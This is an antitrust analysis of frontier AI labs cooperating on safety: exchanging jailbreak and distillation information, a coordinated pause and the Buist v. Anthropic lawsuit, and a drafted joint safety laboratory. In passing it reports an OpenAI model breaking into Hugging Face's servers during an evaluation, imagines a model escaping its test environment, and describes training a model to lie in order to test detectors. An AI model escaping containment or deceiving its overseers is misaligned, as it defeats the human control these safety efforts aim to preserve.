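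The Forum also analyzes what its members know. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method for comparing jailbreaks that could help hackers. The method scores the capabilities a jailbreak unlocks, the range of tasks it works on, and how easy it is to discover and use. It is open for public comment until December 21, 2026, and the Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. This work is systematic study, so it should also qualify under subparagraph (A).

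Two exclusions limit what members can exchange. Section 4301(b)(1) excludes competitors' exchanges of information "relating to costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing, or distribution" of any product or service. Section 4301(b)(5), which Congress added in 1993, does the same for information about production outside the venture. Both apply only if the information "is not reasonably required to carry out the purpose of such venture".

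Even cost information can qualify if the joint research requires it. Suppose three labs study which filter blocks the most jailbreaks for the least computing power. They need to compare what each filter costs to run, which section 4301(b)(1) allows. They do not need to know what each lab charges its customers or how much profit it makes.

The exception in (b)(5) works the same way. If someone has planted harmful text in a public dataset, labs that want to trace the damage need to know which of them trained on it. That is production information, if training a commercial model counts as production, but the investigation requires it. The labs have no similar need to know the size of each other's next training run.

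Congress did not define "reasonably required". The wording suggests something stricter than "useful" but looser than "indispensable", and a court would probably ask whether less detailed information would have been enough. Members can improve their position by stating the venture's purpose precisely, since the exception depends on that purpose. They cannot bring release dates within the exception by declaring that their purpose is to coordinate releases, because the purpose must be one of the seven listed in section 4301(a)(6).

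An exchange that falls outside the Act may still be lawful. In *Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court noted that exchanging price information is not illegal per se. The greater danger is that the exchange becomes evidence of an illegal agreement. If labs tell one another their launch dates and then all launch later than planned, a plaintiff can argue that they agreed to delay.

### Five kinds of information

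The table applies these rules to information that safety researchers at rival labs might want to exchange.

| Information | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak method | Covered | It is a research finding about how safeguards fail |
| An incident report | Covered, apart from commercial details | Other labs need the cause and the fix, but not the lost revenue |
| Indicators of suspect accounts | Doubtful | They help detect attacks, but they are also information about customers |
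| A training-run schedule | Usually excluded | It concerns production or future sales, and safety work seldom requires it |
| A release date | Excluded in almost every case | It concerns marketing and distribution |

Jailbreaks are the easiest case, even when labs share publication dates. The Forum has helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. If competitors know when a lab will publish a jailbreak, they know when their own models will be at greater risk, but not when the lab will launch a product.

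Incident reports need more editing before labs share them. Just Security mentions an OpenAI model that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Other labs that run similar evaluations would want to know how the model got out and which safeguard failed, but they would not need to know which customers were waiting for the model or what the delay cost OpenAI.

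The Forum uses "incident reporting" to mean a formal notice to a government authority after a serious event. A lab that reports to the government on its own is not making an agreement with its competitors, so it does not need the Act. But if the government passed the report on to other labs, the commercial details in it could cause the same problems as a direct exchange.

Training schedules are hard to classify. Section 4301(b)(5) excludes them if training is production. A lab could argue that training is research, in which case (b)(5) would not apply and the schedule might count as "research information" under (a)(6)(F). But a schedule also shows roughly when a product will reach customers, so a court could exclude it under (b)(1) instead. Labs that only want to avoid overloading a shared testing team could tell the team when they need it, without telling one another why.

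### Distillation

Suspect accounts matter most in the dispute over distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, usually more capable one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorized distillation, a common way to make small, cheap models, from adversarial distillation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed information about Chinese labs that used deceptive methods to access the companies' models and distill them on a large scale.

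Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026, that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law and said guidance on adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable".

At the hearing, Meserole said the members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. This is compatible with Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through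 the Forum to detect distillation.

Meserole runs the organization in which the members would have had the conversation, so his account is good evidence of how cautious they have been. It is weaker evidence that the law requires such caution, because he did not identify a rule that would forbid the discussion and did not mention the Act.

The members' distinction between identifying distillation and countering it matches the Act fairly well. A general description of how distillers behave is research information. The next step is exchanging data that would expose a particular campaign. Schnabel and Crane cite a think tank's list of useful data, which includes account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two labs can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. A distiller that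 spreads its requests across several labs might look like an ordinary customer to each, and be detectable only when the labs compare records.

A plaintiff could argue that these records are customer data, not research information, and that they relate to sales or distribution under 4301(b)(1). The labs could answer that they are studying attacks, and that nobody can detect an attack spread across several companies without comparing accounts. Their answer would be stronger if their agreement named detecting distillation as a purpose. The 2025 agreement may already cover it under threats, which include unauthorized access. The labs could also exchange records only for accounts that their own monitoring had flagged, and leave out what those customers paid.

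Congress exempted some exchanges of cybersecurity information from antitrust law in 2015, but Schnabel and Crane think that exemption does not cover the new AI risks. A 2026 bill would add an exemption that covers them.

If each lab uses the shared indicators to decide for itself which accounts to close, the labs have not agreed on whom to serve. But if they all agree to close the same accounts, their agreement restricts the provision of a service, and section 4301(b)(2) excludes it from the Act. That exclusion has no general exception for restrictions the venture reasonably requires, so even a very good security reason would not bring the agreement within the Act.

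The labs also have a commercial reason to stop distillation, because distillers make cheaper competing models. Suppose an American startup trains a small model on outputs it believes its contract allows it to use. One lab flags the account, and three labs agree to cut the startup off. The startup could sue the labs for a boycott and claim treble damages even if they had filed a notification, because the agreement falls outside the definition of a joint venture.

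Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, recommended in Senate testimony that efforts against distillation focus on measures that also help with other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse. Following this advice would also help labs on antitrust grounds, because a system that looks for hackers, would-be bioterrorists and distillers is easier to defend as security work than one aimed only at the labs' competitors.

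### Why unreleased models are hard

Capabilities of concern are the most awkward of the Forum's three categories because a lab that warns its competitors about a dangerous new ability may also reveal how good its next product is. Anthropic's Mythos, initially available only to selected partners, was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of hacking skill. If Anthropic had shared that result with the other members months before it announced the model, they would have learned something useful for defense, but also how far they had to go to catch up.

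Letting a rival test the model reveals even more. The testers can see how well it writes code, how quickly it answers and which tasks it still fails. They can guess when it will go on sale from the timing of the tests. A competitor that learns it is behind may hurry, perhaps at the expense of safety. One that learns it is comfortably ahead may delay its release or keep its prices up, which is the kind of harm antitrust law is concerned with.

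The Act probably covers the testing. Testers cannot avoid learning what a model can do, so the exceptions in (b)(1) and (b)(5) should allow them to learn it. The exceptions would not allow testers to pass that information on to colleagues who plan products or set prices, because the safety work does not require that.

Competitors most want to know which lab will reach a new capability first, and in which month, and industry-wide forecasts don't show that. Outsiders can still predict much of the industry's progress, so labs could argue that competitors learn less than it seems. Meserole cites researchers who forecast in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93 percent.

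Frontier labs could avoid some of this exposure by paying an outside organization to do the work, as many of the rivals in Majewski's study did. An independent tester would examine an unreleased model and give the other members only the attack method and the defense that worked. This would work well for jailbreaks but less well for warnings that a new ability had appeared, because the other labs would at least learn that one of their competitors had a model with that ability.

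## A coordinated pause among labs: conduct the Act excludes

A coordinated pause is an agreement among frontier labs to delay or stop developing or releasing models. The Act protects it less than other kinds of safety cooperation. Labs that test a model together can rely on the Act for the testing. But if they also promise one another to hold the model back, section 4301(b) excludes that promise from the definition of a joint venture. The promise may still be lawful, but the labs would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law and would owe treble damages if they lost.

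### From a conditional offer to a lawsuit

By June 2026 Anthropic had said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes at length from the essay in which Anthropic said this, which was about AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic thought that if one lab stopped alone, another would take the lead, so a useful pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country, each able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

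By the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the break-in at Hugging Face showed how much damage a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. The essay proposed three steps:

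1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the second step needs an agreement among competitors. Amodei called some forms of it "legally challenging" and, as Huamani reported for the Associated Press, asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the labs did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that both remarks are now in a complaint.

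Four subscribers to AI chatbots filed that complaint on September 18 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of a single violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. The subscribers want treble damages and an injunction on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they had served all four companies by October 3 and that none had responded by then. The responses were due on October 14 and 15, but it is unclear what the companies argued. The first case conference is due on December 23, 2026.

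### What the subscribers have to prove

While antitrust plaintiffs usually complain that a price went up, these subscribers complain that they will pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. As Levine explains, they argue that a paid subscription buys access to the best current models and to future improvements, so it is worth less if those improvements come more slowly.

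Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and an illegal slowdown makes the service worth $2 a month less to each of them than it would have been. Their combined loss is $240 million a year, or $720 million in treble damages. The $2 figure would be very hard to prove, because an expert would have to estimate the value of models that nobody built.

The complaint also concedes that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product on sale, because models take months to develop. This seriously weakens the damages claim, which requires a loss that has already happened. It matters less for the injunction, because 15 U.S.C. 26 allows injunctions against threatened harm.

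Most of the evidence of an agreement is public. The complaint alleges that Elon Musk, SpaceXAI's chief executive, posted "Dario is right" within about an hour of Amodei's essay. Altman then agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward.

Competitors can form an agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a group of Texas theaters sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper theaters. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had conspired with one another, because each had complied knowing that the others had received the same request.

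But those distributors had changed their terms, while Musk's post doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. According to the complaint itself, Altman committed only to the first step of the plan, outside evaluators, which doesn't limit anyone's output. Amodei's request for a waiver also suggests that the labs had not yet agreed on the second step.

The alleged private contacts could be more damaging. The complaint says the companies' representatives had met regularly in a working group since July, and OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed on September 15 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been working together for several weeks. A court would need to know what the companies worked on, since a joint safety test is very different from a joint schedule. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest because SpaceXAI is not one of those three companies.

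The Act would not help the defendants much with the alleged agreement. Any joint research the working group did might qualify as a joint venture, but an agreement on how fast each lab improves its own products would not.

### How the exclusions differ

Five of the eight exclusions in section 4301(b) apply to restrictions that a pause agreement might contain. Their exceptions vary a great deal.

| Exclusion | What it removes from the definition | Exception |
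|---|---|---|
| (b)(2) | Restricting, requiring or "otherwise involving" a member's marketing, distribution or provision of any product or service | Distributing the venture's own product among its members; licensing or transferring intellectual property the venture developed |
| (b)(3) | Restricting or requiring the sale, licensing or sharing of things the venture did not develop, or a member's other research | What members reasonably need to prevent misuse of proprietary information or of the venture's results |
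| (b)(4) | Allocating a market with a competitor | None |
| (b)(6) | Restricting, requiring or "otherwise involving" production outside the venture | None |
| (b)(8) | Restricting or requiring a member's participation in any other activity, alone or with others | What the venture's purpose reasonably requires |

An activity falls outside the definition if any one exclusion applies. Labs therefore can't bring a release delay within the definition by proving that their joint research requires it. That proof would meet the exception in (b)(8), but (b)(2) has no such exception and would still exclude the delay. Congress made this priority explicit by opening (b)(8) with "except as provided in paragraphs (2), (3), and (6)".

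Even the narrow reading of the exclusions that could protect joint testing does not protect a pause, because a pause is meant to influence what members sell outside the venture.

### Five terms of a pause agreement

The table shows how the exclusions apply to five promises that labs might make. The last column gives a narrower version of each that could stay within the Act.

| Promise | Exclusions that apply | Narrower version |
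|---|---|---|
| Delay releases together | (b)(2), and (b)(4) if the labs divide customers or markets | The venture decides when to give its own testing tool to its members |
| Cap the size of training runs | (b)(6) if training is production, (b)(3) if it is research | A cap on the venture's joint experiments |
| Halt work on a model that fails a test | (b)(2), (b)(3) and (b)(6) | Stopping the joint test |
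| Do no rival safety research | (b)(3) | A limited restriction that protects a member's secrets |
| Adopt a jointly developed safeguard | (b)(2) and probably (b)(6) | A license that each lab may use or ignore |

If three labs agree that none of them will release a new model before March 1, they have restricted the provision of their own products, which (b)(2) excludes regardless of the delay's length or the reason for it. An equal delay for everyone does not divide a market, so (b)(4) would not apply unless, for example, the labs let one of them serve hospitals during the delay and another serve banks.

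The Act excludes a cap on the computing power labs use to train commercial models, whether that training counts as research or production. If it is production, (b)(6) excludes the cap without exception. If it is research, (b)(3) excludes the cap unless the labs need it to protect proprietary information, which a limit on computing power doesn't do.

Suppose two labs are testing an unreleased model and it breaks out of its test environment. They can stop the experiment, delete the test copy and share what they learned, because these steps are part of the joint research. The Act excludes a promise that the developer will also stop training or selling the model. The developer may still stop after reading the results if it makes that decision itself.

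If three labs agreed to build one good detector of deceptive behavior together and drop the three they were each building, (b)(3) would exclude that agreement, even though it could save money. A much narrower promise could be covered by the Act, such as a lab's promise to keep a researcher who had seen its partner's confidential training methods off a competing project for six months.

**A duty to adopt a safeguard** is the closest case. Suppose a venture develops a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and each lab promises to build it into every model it sells. Paragraph (b)(2) covers agreements "requiring, or otherwise involving" the provision of a product, and a condition on every sale fits those words easily, though the labs could argue that the promise concerns how their products work and leaves them free to sell as much as they like. Subparagraph (b)(2)(C) lets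 the venture license the filter to its members, so the labs could get most of the benefit without the duty. They could also require the filter on computers that the venture uses for experiments, since (b)(8) allows restrictions that the joint work needs.

### What exclusion means for the labs

Section 4301(b) excludes activities, not whole ventures. If labs put a pause clause in a testing agreement, the testing can keep its protection even though the clause is excluded. In a lawsuit, the court would then have to separate the harm the testing caused from the harm the pause caused.

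Describing the pause in a notification would not limit the damages for it, because section 4303 protects only the conduct of a joint venture. The disclosure might also prompt the Justice Department to open an inquiry.

Exclusion does not make the pause illegal, but leaves it subject to the law that applied before 1984, which is more flexible than the Act in one respect. Under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is subordinate to a genuine collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. The Act's exclusions in (b)(2) and (b)(6) have no such exception. If two labs agreed to delay a launch by ten days to finish a joint test, the Act would not protect the delay, but the labs could reasonably ask a court to treat it as ancillary.

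An industry-wide pause is harder to describe that way, because holding back models is its main purpose. Felstead expects a plaintiff to call it an output restriction, and quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn "output limitation" per se. The labs could point out that the Court instead applied the rule of reason in that case, which concerned limits on televised college football, under the exception for sports leagues. But the Court still struck down the limits, and AI labs, unlike teams in a league, can sell their products without agreeing on anything.

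The labs might also deny that a pause reduces output, since they would keep selling their existing models, perhaps to more people every month. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plaintiffs in *Buist* answer that the rate of improvement is part of what competitors sell. Their argument is stronger against a halt in development than against a common set of tests that usually delays a release by a week.

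### Can safety justify a pause?

Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the labs would still need a justification it accepts. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Justice Department sued in 1972, and the society answered that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger "the public health, safety, and welfare".

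The Supreme Court rejected the defense without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that under the rule of reason a court considers how a restraint affects competition, and defendants may not argue that competition itself is unreasonable. It called the society's position "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, since cars, drugs and aircraft parts can be dangerous too. Eight years later, on much the same grounds, it rejected the dentists' argument that withholding X-rays from insurers protected patients' health.

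A lab's lawyers could try to distinguish the case. The engineers had banned price competition on every project, safe or not, and hoped that better work would follow, whereas labs that paused after a failed test would be responding to a specific danger.

Felstead suggests another difference, that the worst AI risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have bought nothing from the labs. The scale of the danger is a better distinction than who bears it, which probably helps less than it seems to. When a badly designed bridge collapses, most of the people on it did not hire the engineer either, and the Court knew that.

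Supporters of a pause can also explain why separate decisions would not work. Each lab may want to slow down but fear that the others won't. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. The labs could use this at the third step of the rule of reason as evidence that nothing less restrictive would work. But they reach that step only if they have already shown a benefit to competition, and preventing a catastrophe is a different kind of benefit.

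Courts have sometimes been more generous. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court ordered a fuller hearing on an agreement among the Ivy League colleges and MIT not to compete on financial aid, partly because the agreement might have let more poor students attend and so widened their choice of college. The labs could similarly argue that buyers want safe models and that a disaster would shrink the market for everyone. *Allied Tube* gives this some support, since the Supreme Court accepted there that private safety standards can help competition. But companies can still compete to meet a standard, and buyers can use it to identify safe products. A pause would stop the labs from competing on new models until it ended.

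Judges have good reasons to be wary. A slowdown would spare each lab the cost of racing the others, so labs could agree to one for profit as well as for safety. Amodei's essay promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase the complaint quotes. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

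A judge would also have to weigh the danger against what the public loses by waiting. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and also that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If both are true, it is very difficult to decide how long a pause should last, and an antitrust trial is a poor way to do it. Under *Professional Engineers*, such choices belong to Congress. A court that followed that decision would most likely reject safety as a complete defense, though it might be more lenient toward a short pause triggered by an independent test.

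### Alaga and Schuett's scheme, from unilateral to contractual

The risk also depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance, have proposed a scheme built on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. Researchers investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

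The scheme's joint testing and joint investigation count as research under the Act, and a notice that a model has failed can qualify if it leaves out commercial details. The Act excludes a binding promise to pause. Felstead compares three versions of the scheme, and the table lists them by how much the labs promise.

| Version | Who decides on a pause | What the labs promise one another | Antitrust risk |
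|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab, under public pressure | Nothing | Low |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each lab | Nothing directly, but one lab's failure stops the others | Uncertain, but more defensible than a direct agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs, under terms they have all signed | To stop when the terms require it | High, with a real chance of the per se rule |

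A lab that decides on its own to pause does not violate section 1, which requires an agreement. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the delay among the company's voluntary steps. If Anthropic decided on the delay alone, its subscribers have no claim under section 1, even if they wait longer for a better model.

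A conditional offer is less safe. An offer that no one accepts doesn't violate section 1, but the FTC can treat an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition under 15 U.S.C. 45. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over remarks on a public investor call that the FTC considered an invitation to the company's only competitor. Valassis was talking about prices, so the comparison with Anthropic's offer to pause is imperfect. A lab can avoid the problem by announcing what it will do without saying what it wants in return.

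With a shared auditor, no lab signs anything with a competitor, but under *Interstate Circuit* a court could still find an agreement among the labs if each knew that the others had signed matching contracts and that the contracts made sense only if everyone signed. Such a finding is more likely because one lab's failure triggers another lab's pause. Without that link, the auditor would tell each lab only whether its own model had passed, and the contracts would look like contracts for ordinary testing services. But the scheme would lose much of its value, because a second lab with a similar model could continue after the first lab's model failed.

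A full pausing agreement is the most likely to work and the easiest to attack in court. To trust one another, the labs need clear terms, inspections and a penalty for anyone who cheats. A price-fixing cartel needs the same things, and a plaintiff could use them to prove that the agreement existed and what it required. Felstead thinks a lab's lawyers could have good reason to advise against signing, even if they expected to win, because the case could last for years and state attorneys general could sue regardless of what the federal agencies decided.

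The problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a defined threshold. Each lab would then stop because the law required it to, and would not need a promise from its competitors.

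## A joint safety laboratory of three labs, drafted to fit the Act

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said at a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The companies have disclosed little about this work, and most of what is known concerns a plan for a standards body. A shared research laboratory would fit the Act much better, as long as its contract did not govern each lab's own products.

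### What is known of the three-lab work

Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He cited the airline industry as a precedent, because airlines may share sensitive information when it concerns safety (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a waiver three days earlier, so the partners seem to disagree about how much legal help they need.

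The idea for the standards body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He modeled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), they had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

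The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set rules for outside testing and incident reports, and certify auditors. According to 李's Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority's working group had not decided whether it should also test models itself. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations.

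This plan would be hard to fit into the Act. To qualify as a standards development organization, the authority would have to open its committees to everyone affected and keep the three founders from dominating them. As a joint venture it could run tests, but section 4301(b)(2) would exclude any rule that kept members from releasing a model that failed. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most of them to join such a body and a federal agency supervises it. The labs' authority would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already called the large labs' safety proposals "a cartel by another name".

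It is unclear how far the plan has advanced since September, or whether the three companies have signed anything. If they have, they may have missed the notification deadline. For example, a written agreement signed on September 1 to form a joint venture would have required notification by November 30.

### A hypothetical laboratory and its purpose clause

The laboratory described here is hypothetical. Three American frontier labs each contribute $100 million a year and some of their staff. The laboratory tests models for dangerous behavior, studies how they work internally, and develops safeguards. The labs can run it under a contract alone, since the Act does not require a separate company. If they set one up, they should name it in the notification too.

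The purpose clause brings the work within the Act's definition. It also affects what the members may tell one another, because the exceptions for commercial information depend on what the venture's purpose reasonably requires. It might read:

> The Laboratory will conduct joint research on the safety and security of AI models. It will (a) design and run tests of released and unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, deceptive behavior and safeguard failures; (b) study how models work internally; (c) develop methods to prevent misuse and loss of control, and build experimental models and prototype tools to test those methods; and (d) exchange and analyze the research information that this work requires, including information about attacks. The Laboratory may publish its results and license them to others. Each member will decide alone whether, when and on what terms to develop, release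 or sell its own products.

Items (a) and (b) follow the Act's wording on systematic study, (c) follows its wording on engineering techniques and experimental models, and (d) follows its wording on research information. Because (d) mentions attacks, the members have some basis for comparing records of suspicious accounts, which would otherwise look like customer data.

The last sentence makes it harder for a plaintiff to find a promise about releases in the contract, and it shows the staff what they may not discuss. It would not protect members who coordinated their launches anyway. The drafters should also leave out harmless-sounding goals such as "promoting responsible deployment", because they could help a plaintiff argue that the venture was partly about when to sell models.

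### The notification

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Venture Notice*, a template for a research venture's public notice, calls for very little detail. The table-saw makers' 2003 notice is a better model for a small group of powerful rivals, because it explained how the members would share confidential information and license the results. MLCommons's notice is a useful guide to breadth. A description that borrows from both could read:

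> The venture's planned activity is joint research on the safety and security of AI models. This research includes testing models for dangerous capabilities and safeguard failures, studying their internal workings, and developing experimental models and prototype safeguards. The members will exchange confidential research information, publish results after a security review, and license the resulting tools on non-discriminatory terms.

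As with MLCommons, the list of members should include every company in each lab's corporate group whose staff or computers the laboratory will use. The Department of Justice's January 2025 notice about the defense consortium, for example, lists only Google Public Sector LLC, the Google company that sells to governments.

The calendar below assumes that the labs sign on January 12, 2027.

| Date | Event | What follows |
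|---|---|---|
| January 12 | The labs sign the agreement | Work can start, and the 90 days begin |
| January 19 | They file with both agencies | The government has 30 days to publish a notice |
| February 18 | The notice is due | The limit on damages starts on publication, or about now if the notice is late |
| April 12 | Last day for an original filing | Nothing, because the labs have already filed |
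| June 1 | A fourth lab joins | The venture must report the change by August 30 |
| September 1 | The members plan to run a safeguard as a service | They should file an additional notification before they start |

The labs gain a lot by filing in the first week. If they waited until April 12, the limit on damages might not start until about May 12, and anyone who sued in the first four months could claim treble damages.

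A fixed quarterly schedule for updates is slightly too slow. If the laboratory filed on the fifteenth of every third month, a member that joined on July 16 would appear in the October 15 filing, 91 days later and one day past the 90-day limit. A venture with three or four members can avoid this by reporting each change within a week or two.

### Research or production?

The laboratory would make trained models and software, so its members need to know whether this work counts as production, which would make the conditions in section 4306 apply.

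Training a test model is research. Suppose the laboratory trains a small model to lie under certain conditions, then checks whether an interpretability tool can detect the lie. Subparagraph (C) of the definition covers "experimental production", and this model is an experiment that nobody will sell. The conditions in section 4306 apply only to production under subparagraph (D), so they do not apply here. The size of the model should not matter, but a plaintiff would have a better argument if the laboratory trained a large model that the members later put in their products, since the experiment would start to look like joint product development.

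Releasing a tool usually counts as research too. The definition lets a venture grant "licenses for the results", and publishing software under an open license grants such a license. Operating the tool for other people is different because the laboratory is then providing a service.

| What the laboratory does | Likely status | If the main facilities are in London |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a flawed model for experiments | Research | The limit on damages still applies |
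| Publishes a test or an interpretability tool under an open license | Research | The limit still applies |
| Trains a filter that members copy into their own products | Arguable | The limit is uncertain |
| Runs the filter as a service for members | Production | No limit for the service |
| Sells the filter service to outside customers | Production, but 4301(b)(2) probably excludes the selling | No limit |

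The filter that members copy is the hardest to classify. It is ready for use in a commercial product, and making it is the kind of joint manufacture that Congress added to the Act in 1993, though the members could call it a licensed research result because each lab decides whether to use it. The members could reduce the doubt by having the laboratory develop the training method and letting each lab train its own filter, but the final training would then be done three times, which is wasteful if the filter is large.

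Alternatively, the labs could keep the limit on damages however a court classified the filter. To do so, they would put the main facilities in the United States, list the production of safety tools among the venture's purposes, and disclose their nationalities, as a production venture must. If they used data centers they already owned, they would also have to show that the filter was a "new product or technology", which should not be difficult for a new safeguard.

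### A foreign member, or a laboratory in London

A foreign member would not affect the Act's protections for the laboratory's research, though other laws, such as export controls, might limit what the labs could share.

The newcomer's nationality matters because the venture would also produce tools. A British lab should pass the equal-treatment test. For a Chinese lab, counsel would need to check how Chinese law treats American companies in joint production. If that treatment was unequal, the three American labs could preserve their limit on damages by keeping the Chinese lab in the research venture and producing the tools through a separate venture without it.

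If the laboratory produced tools, it might be unclear which of its facilities was the principal one. The researchers might work in London while the chips that train the filter are in Texas. The members could reasonably argue that the Texas data center is the principal facility, because the training happens there and most of the money is probably spent there. No court seems to have considered the question for software.

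Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, could investigate the laboratory under British law, and British customers could sue in Britain. An American notification would not limit those suits. Both risks would remain to some extent even if all the work took place in California, because the members sell their models in Britain.

### Would the laboratory pass the rule of reason?

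A court would judge the laboratory's research under the rule of reason, as section 4302 requires, but the members could still lose an antitrust suit. A plaintiff would start by defining a market in which the three labs are dominant. The figures below are invented and assume that all research groups are the same size.

| Research market | Groups able to do the work | Combined share of the three labs |
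|---|---|---|
| Testing the most capable models, American developers only | 5 | 60% |
| The same, with foreign developers | 8 | 38% |
| All AI safety research, including universities, nonprofits and government institutes | 20 | 15% |

The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 had a safe harbor for collaborations whose members held no more than 20 percent of the market. ICLE, a law and economics research center, wants the agencies to restore it and to add a 25 percent safe harbor for research. The laboratory would qualify for either one only if the market were defined as broadly as possible. A venture that exceeds the thresholds can still be lawful, but its members would have to defend it on its facts.

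A court might well define a different market for each project. Universities can study the internals of any model released for download, so the labs would face many competitors in interpretability. Only a developer and those it invites can test its unreleased models, but the three labs were never competing to test one another's. Their collaboration could reduce competition only in designing the tests, which outsiders can also do, though perhaps less well without access to the newest models.

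The number of remaining rivals also matters. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar work. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI are obvious candidates, and the Act lets a court consider capacity abroad. Foreign capacity may count for more here than in manufacturing, because anyone can read a published safety method, whereas goods have to be shipped. But a plaintiff could answer that some of these four companies, whatever their resources, have shown little interest in the same research.

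The work the three members do outside the laboratory may matter more than any of this. Suppose each has 100 safety researchers. If each sends all 100 to the laboratory, one program replaces three. If each sends only 20, three independent teams of 80 remain, and each member can still try to sell a safer product than its rivals. The contract should therefore let every member do competing safety research, alone or with others. The members should also avoid agreeing not to hire one another's researchers, since that would restrict competition for people who are already scarce.

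If the laboratory kept its results to itself, other companies could also claim that the leading ones were shutting them out. Singh made this argument in ProMarket about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Google could secure its browser while smaller rivals waited. Singh thinks a court could treat this as a joint refusal to deal. The argument is weaker if Anthropic alone chose the participants, since a supplier can usually choose its customers. It would be stronger against three competitors that developed a safeguard together and agreed to withhold it from a fourth.

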